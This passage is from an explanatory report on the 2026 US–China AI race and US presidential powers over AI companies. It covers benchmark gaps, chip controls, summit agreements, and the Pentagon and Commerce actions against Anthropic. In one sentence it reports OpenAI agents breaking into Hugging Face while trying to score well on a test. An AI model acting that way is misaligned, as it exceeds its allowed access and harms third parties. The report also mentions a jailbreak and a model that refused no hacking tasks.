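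Other groups use different tests. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, keeps a separate scale for cybersecurity, and lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private, so developers cannot look up their questions.

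| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mid-2026 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
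| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably matters most. A developer can train a model on a public test's questions, by accident or on purpose, and the score then overstates the model's ability. If private tests are more accurate, the estimates of three or four months understate the US lead. The gap also looks wider in cybersecurity, where governments have the most reason to care about it.

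Counting from release dates makes the gap look small for another reason, which is that it measures each open model's lag on the day of release, when the lag is smallest. If nobody releases a better open model for two months, a gap of 3.4 months grows to 5.4.

China has clearly narrowed the gap with the United States since 2024, but it is much less clear that the gap is still narrowing. On the Artificial Analysis index, it shrank by about two thirds between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. AISI also found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. But Epoch AI put the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

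### What tests of released models miss

The gap between open and closed models is only a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. A Chinese company might have a closed model better than any it gives away, and these comparisons would leave it out.

Estimates based on release dates also leave out models that nobody outside the company can use. If an American company uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, while a Chinese company publishes its model after one month, the real gap is three months wider than the release dates suggest. Outsiders can rarely check these delays, which matter more now that companies use their own models to build the next ones.

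The American advantage in computing capacity looks much larger. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%. The figures are from March 2025 and the dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the five-to-one ratio is a rough guide to 2026. Capacity matters even between countries with equally good models, because the one with more chips can run more copies and more experiments. In the scenario where thousands of AI systems doing research compress a decade of progress into a year, most of a country's advantage would come from how many copies it can run.

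Money may matter as much as chips. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the long-run position of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Closed models earn money from valuable tasks that open models cannot yet do, and their makers may be able to improve them directly from customers' feedback. Open developers have to fund each new training run even though they give their models away.

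Benchmarks also don't measure how widely a country uses AI. A country whose models are six months behind could still benefit more from AI if its factories, hospitals and offices adopted it two years sooner.

Chinese models are much further behind on safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a nonprofit. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Even if it had refused, users could have trained the refusals away, because a developer cannot enforce a guardrail on a model that other people run. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the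 update, at roughly $1,000 each.

This gives Trump's side a fair argument. An American rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of American products might delay it by only a few months, after which anyone could download a Chinese model that has it. This also makes an agreement with China more valuable, because American rules cannot control Chinese models.

### What a lead buys

Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead. If they were six months ahead and slowed to half their normal pace, a rival that kept working at that normal pace would catch up in twelve months. More generally, if the leader is *g* months ahead, measured in work at its normal pace, and slows to a fraction *r* of that pace, then after *t* months it has advanced by *rt* and the rival by *t*. The rival draws level when *t* = *g* + *rt*, so the lead lasts *g*/(1 − *r*) months.

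| The leader's pace | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses two weeks a year | 6.5 years | 13 years | 19.5 years |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Half | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Full stop | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The top row bears on Trump's claim that restraint helps China. If a safety measure such as embedded evaluators delays a company by two weeks a year, it would take more than six years to erase even a three-month lead. Nobody knows how long the delay would actually be, but it would have to be far longer for China to take the lead as a result.

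The other rows are less encouraging for Amodei. At half pace for twelve months, the leader does six months' work and gains six months for safety. Stopping completely gains the same six months sooner. However the leader spreads the slowdown, a lead of *g* months gives *g* months of extra time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than any of the measured leads would provide. The rest would have to come from China slowing down as well. If the leader works at a fraction *r* of its normal pace and the rival slows to a fraction *s* of the leader's normal pace, the lead lasts *g*/(*s* − *r*) months, or indefinitely if *s* is no larger than *r*. With the leader at half pace and the rival at three quarters, a six-month lead would last two years.

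All this assumes that the rival makes its progress alone, but real followers also copy the leader. They can read its papers, hire its staff and train on its models' answers, a technique known as distillation. A rival that could only copy would never overtake the leader, because it would have nothing left to copy once it drew level.

Take a rival that makes half the leader's normal progress through its own research and the rest by copying. Copying gets harder as the gap closes, since there is less left to learn. If the gap is steady at six months when the leader goes at full pace, then a gap of *G* changes by *r* − 1/2 − *G*/12 each month. The results differ a good deal from the table:

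- If the leader slows to three quarters of its pace, the gap shrinks toward three months and stays there. Against an independent rival the lead would be gone in two years.
- At half pace, 2.2 months of lead remain after a year, when an independent rival would have drawn level.
- If the leader stops altogether, the rival needs 8.3 months to catch up instead of six.

So when the follower depends on the leader, the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down and gains less by speeding up. If the leader went 50% faster, an independent rival would fall further and further behind, but the gap to this dependent one would never exceed twelve months of normal progress. The share of one half is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real share for China.

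A spy who copied the parameters of the best American model would end much of the lead in a day, however fast the Americans were working. Better security therefore protects the lead without anyone having to race. The formulas also depend on progress being steady. If AI research suddenly began to speed itself up, a month lost just before that point would matter far more than a month lost today.

### What China is pursuing

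China's official plans mostly focus on using AI widely, while the race argument assumes that China wants the same prize as the United States. The Chinese government did set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life, with adoption of new smart devices and AI agents passing 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

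The National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) published a joint statement by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. The statement pairs China's "AI Plus" with the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". Both delegations agreed that AI poses systemic risks no single country can handle alone.

Researchers disagree about how much the official plans reveal. Ó hÉigeartaigh, as the previous section mentioned, thinks the idea that China is racing to superintelligence is largely an American invention. But Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek gives human-level AI as its aim. Both can be true, because a government can care mainly about adoption while its companies try to build the most advanced AI. China's good models don't settle whether the government is racing, since a country that wanted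 cheap AI for its factories would build much the same ones. A state crash program would more likely show up as chips concentrated in one or two enormous projects.

China could focus on wide adoption of AI and still be competing with the United States. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have historically gained power more by spreading a new general-purpose technology through their economies than by inventing it first. If Ding is right, the United States could build every frontier model first and still lose ground. That would count against Trump's slogan, but it would not be a reason for Americans to worry less about China.

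China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules, so government checks before release do not seem to prevent developers from competing.

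That evidence is limited, because China regulates what AI tells its citizens far more strictly than the harm AI might do to computers abroad. The 2023 measures mainly address content and social stability, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. GLM-5.2 was developed under this system and still refused none of the hacking tasks it received.

### Selling chips to a rival

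If a small lead decides everything, the United States should be very reluctant to sell China the chips that would reduce it, but American policy has been less consistent. The government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, the same month he said there would be only one winner, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The United States later announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

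There is a serious case for selling chips to China. Sales bring in money for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times in July 2026 said that more curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency, but they would say so whether or not the curbs were hurting. The case for selling is also about the long run, and someone who expects one country to win everything within a few years should not worry much about Chinese chip factories in the 2030s. The December decision therefore makes very little sense if Trump takes "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" literally, though it does make sense if he sees AI as an immensely valuable industry.

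Chip controls also weaken the argument against guardrails. If they hold China to 80% of its former pace, a country that starts six months ahead and slows to half pace would stay ahead for 20 months instead of 12. Someone can therefore favor both strict chip controls and slower development at home, because the controls give the United States more time before China catches up.

China objects to US export controls, but the two governments have largely kept them out of their negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the trade board set up at the May 2026 summit appeared to cover only "non-sensitive goods", leaving out advanced chips, AI and export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends continuing to keep export controls out of the talks and holding modest exchanges on shared technical dangers such as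 cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems. Leaving export controls out seems sensible, since a dispute about chips could easily take up the whole meeting.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk.

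When Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they reached one clear understanding, that people and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at the Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to start a new dialogue. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first on AI under his administration. Preparations were therefore well under way when Trump said that AI needed no guardrail but a strong president.

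The teams met the weekend after those posts. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as part of a wider round of trade consultations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted the talks with what Trump was telling the public.

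Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next day Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi, speaking beside Trump, said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

Both governments put two commitments from the visit in writing, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They appear in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages side by side. Their wording is nearly identical, but the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

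The White House had announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The name itself is unimportant, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed.

The Chinese side reports a third point. In the Chinese record of the talks, Xi tells Trump that the two countries *can* jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). Two days later, foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders *had agreed* to do this (Guangming Online, 2026, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*). The American passage on AI covers only the dialogue and the channel.

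The incident channel could be useful. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken the attack for an American operation, and US officials would have needed a quick, credible way to explain what had happened. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify, or what each government would have to tell the other. Without those definitions, either government can decide during a crisis that the agreement does not apply.

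### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. In an NBC interview reported by BigGo Finance, Trump said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two men's positions at the meeting.

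China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on guardrails. It says Xi called on both countries to improve communication, guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not say that Trump accepted this recommendation.

Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent added that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

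On its face this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker in form. Bessent announced it on television, and the Chinese account published by Xinhua does not mention military AI. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The missing details matter a great deal, because "involved" describes both a person who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine and a general who spends a week planning the operation.

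The two governments have committed on paper to talk and to tell each other about certain unspecified incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Even so, the talks undermine the most pessimistic premise of the race argument, that China will refuse restraint whatever the United States does. China's position is still unknown, because it has not yet had to accept or refuse any demanding limit. The talks are also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that a president is guardrail enough, because a president has no authority over Chinese laboratories and needs Xi's cooperation to influence them.

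### How Beijing and Europe answered

The Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" intended to give the United States the advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Beijing had some reason for its suspicion, since Amodei wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump, by contrast, had written that doubts about AI please only China.

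China's tone soon became friendlier. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". This is close to the opposite of Trump's position. It also suits China well, because a country that is behind loses less than the leader if everyone accepts limits, and calling for rules makes China look responsible to governments that Trump leaves out when he talks about winning. Beijing has been courting those governments with free models and formal partnerships. According to Asia Times, it signed up 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi may be sincere, but his statements so far haven't required him to give anything up.

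The European Union's AI Act was already law before Trump's post. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU. Britain, which is outside the EU, has no comparable statute and relies more on government testing through AISI.

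American companies have worked under the duties in Europe's AI Act for more than a year and are still ahead of Chinese ones. This is weak evidence against the claim that rules would make the United States lose the AI race to China, because the European Commission had no power under the Act to fine the companies until August 2026.

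## The powers a president already has over AI companies

Trump was partly right when he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. A president can cut an AI company off from federal customers, stop it from serving foreigners, make it hand over information and direct prosecutors to investigate it. In June 2026 the administration used one of these powers so forcefully that Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide. But Congress wrote the laws behind these powers to deal with spies, weapons, wartime shortages and fraud. None gives a president general authority to require a safety test before a company releases a model, or to halt the training of a dangerous one.

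### Procurement and the supply-chain laws

The government can always stop buying a product it doesn't want. A supply-chain risk designation, which is a federal finding that a supplier endangers national security, goes further by also keeping the supplier's products out of work that other contractors do for the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws. Two resulting rulings, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), explain how the laws work.

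A 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the defense secretary exclude a company from national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. The secretary can do this if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) has looser wording. It lets an agency head bar a company from contracts and subcontracts because of a risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology.

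Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2010 law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The 2018 law normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond first, though the agency head can postpone both in urgent cases. Neither law lets officials forbid contractors to use the product in work unrelated to the government. Officials also can't use either law to make the supplier change its product, except through the threat of lost sales.

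### Anthropic's two conditions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

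Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

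The Pentagon believed that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to fight, within the law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time whenever the Pentagon needed an exception. He also described Claude as a "black box", a system whose workings its users cannot inspect, and doubted that the Pentagon could trust Anthropic in wartime.

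This argument is serious because a commander who depends on several AI suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden operations, could learn mid-mission that one of them objects. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on this ground for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

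Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

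Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and also barred companies doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal notices dated 3 March reached the company a day later.

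Agencies obeyed quickly. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". But on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and also in Washington because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same on 8 April, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an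 active conflict. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the appeals ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went against the government on nearly every point. She held that:

- The 2010 law concerns covert sabotage, and arguing openly about contract terms is nothing of the kind.
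- The evidence of any risk of sabotage was very thin. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new one. Michael first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later spoke only of the risk from future versions.
- The Pentagon broke its own procedure. Nothing in its files discussed milder measures, and Michael wrote the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, though the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.
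- The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and gave it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's boycott. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a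 contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting regulation.

The different wording of the laws explains some of the disagreement. It is easier to call Anthropic "any person" who might "manipulate" software than "an adversary" who might "subvert" it. The judges also looked at different restrictions. Lin concentrated on those in the contract, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce, while Katsas gave more weight to those the company trains into the model. His point has some merit, because a model trained on general principles might refuse an order that no contract mentions. But every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, and in the California case the government admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association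 CCIA, criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain about their legal position.

As a result, the designation under the 2018 law still stands, but Lin's order set aside the other designation and the boycott. Axios expected the government to appeal her ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November.

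### The 18-day export ban

The Commerce Department's power over AI models comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a license before a company sends sensitive technology to foreigners. It can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter. Commerce fairly regularly uses these letters to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

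On 12 June 2026 Lutnick sent one to Anthropic. It covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although AP's reports on Trump's posts mention a ban on only one. Fable 5 was Anthropic's new model for the public, and Mythos 5 was a version for vetted organizations without some of the cybersecurity safeguards. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model without a license, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the order also affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos.

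The government acted because another company said it had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could have given hackers powerful cyber abilities. Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic had declined, according to an administration official who spoke to Axios, as reported in RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

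Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak mattered. The company had seen it used only to find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

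On 26 June Commerce let around 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

The letter's legality is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several things that were new about it. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its parameters or code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked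 that power. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the controls ended so quickly that a court may never settle the matter.

This episode is the best evidence for Trump's claim, because the government took a frontier model off the market in an evening with no new law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI, without sending a letter, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI, which had just seen what could happen to a company that declined, agreed.

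But the ban stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was American. A company that checked passports could have kept selling to American hackers. The letter was also private, so other developers couldn't use it to learn what they had to fix. Just Security's analysis concludes that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may be left with only one-off private directives like this one.

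### "Back on the right side"

By September the Commerce Department had reconciled with Anthropic. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", Lutnick said in a 1 September interview published in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had repaired the relationship in talks with Lutnick and the national cyber director. That week Brown also publicly praised a Trump post supporting data centers.

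The Pentagon said its ban on Anthropic was still in force. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) quotes a post by Michael on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Within three days, one part of the administration had vouched for the company and another had called it a security threat. Eleven days later, Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

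Trump did not say what those things were. The export ban fits his words better than the Pentagon's designation, because in that case officials believed the models were dangerous. The Pentagon dispute would be an odd example of a president serving as a guardrail, since the administration was punishing a company for keeping guardrails, including one against weapons that kill without a human decision.

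### Wartime, emergency and criminal law

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets a president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first when this promotes the national defense. It also lets a president direct scarce materials and services to particular uses and collect information about an industry. Biden's reporting rule relied on the power to collect information. The rule covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, who did not need anyone's approval to release them.

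It is uncertain whether the act could have forced Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject an order for something it does not already supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The government could have answered that Claude was an existing product and that terms of use cannot override national defense. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide the question.

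The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies when a president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use this power to stop an American company from selling AI to a hostile government or accepting its money, but the law does not cover an American company training a model in Texas for American customers. Congress also exempted information and personal communications, which is one reason judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under this law in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not let the president impose tariffs.

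Trump's "CRIMINAL" power over AI comes mostly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It punishes people who intentionally break into computers or intentionally damage them by sending code, with up to ten years in prison for a first serious offense. A person who tells an AI agent to attack a hospital is as guilty as one who types the commands. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so police can act before a hacker succeeds.

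July's attack on Hugging Face would be harder to prosecute. OpenAI's agents broke in while trying to score well on a test, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a person intended the break-in. Carelessness about what the agents might do is probably not enough, however much damage they cause. Hugging Face could sue, but a lawsuit, like a prosecution, comes after the harm. Criminal law is therefore least effective against the accidents that Amodei fears most.

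### The Federal Trade Commission and Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company advertises a model as thoroughly tested when it isn't, the commission can act against it as it would over a false claim about a car. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can likewise act when a company misleads investors. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* describes how both agencies now apply their ordinary rules on deception to statements about AI. These rules punish false promises, so a company that promises little and tells the truth about it has little to fear from them.

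The FTC can also act against practices likely to cause consumers substantial harm, and it can order companies to answer detailed questions. In September 2025 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Meta, xAI and others about chatbots that act as companions to children. In 2021 it made the company behind a photo app delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. The FTC's powers are probably the most flexible of any federal agency's, but its job is to protect consumers, and it has never tried to use those powers against a catastrophic risk.

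Until 2026, a president had limited control over how the commission used these powers. Congress allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court sided with him 6–3 and overruled the 1935 decision. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that officials who use the president's power must stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

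The decision directly concerned only the FTC. But members of dozens of other agencies have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove them at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

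*Slaughter* supports Trump's claim to hold regulatory power, since he can now dismiss commissioners who won't use it as he wants or who use it against his wishes. The ruling also limits the kind of agency Congress could create. A new AI safety commission that issued binding rules or took companies to court would probably answer to the president too, and it could not point to a history like the Federal Reserve's. The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to restrain a president, such as requiring a supermajority of commissioners, so that at least one from the other party must agree. That would make the commission harder for a president to misuse but slower to act.

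### Acting without Congress

A president facing a dangerous AI project might order the company to stop. Harry Truman did something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him that June in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holding that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act then allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met the law's conditions.

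Judges now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances. Power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president goes against what Congress wants, because then only the president's own constitutional powers can justify the action.

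No statute authorizes a president to order a halt to a training run. Bills to pause or ban advanced AI are pending, but Congress has neither passed nor rejected one, so such an order would probably fall in the zone of twilight. Truman's case was weaker in one respect, because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes. Judges might well let an order to an AI company stand for a while if there were good evidence of immediate danger, but otherwise they would probably see it as a seizure of private property.

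*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic. The company argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude. Judge Lin rejected this claim because Anthropic had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump lacked any constitutional authority for the order. She also cited a 1994 Supreme Court ruling that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute. Anthropic won in her court instead on free speech, due process and the limits of the 2010 law.

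Courts also take time. Truman's government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks, and the export ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A president can therefore sometimes stop a company for as long as an emergency lasts, whether or not the law allows it. This helps only if the president learns of the danger in time, and companies have no general duty to tell the government about it.

### Tests, training runs and incidents

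No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The Pentagon can test what it buys, and Commerce can make tests a condition of an export license. The June 2026 executive order set up a review of new models, but companies take part voluntarily.

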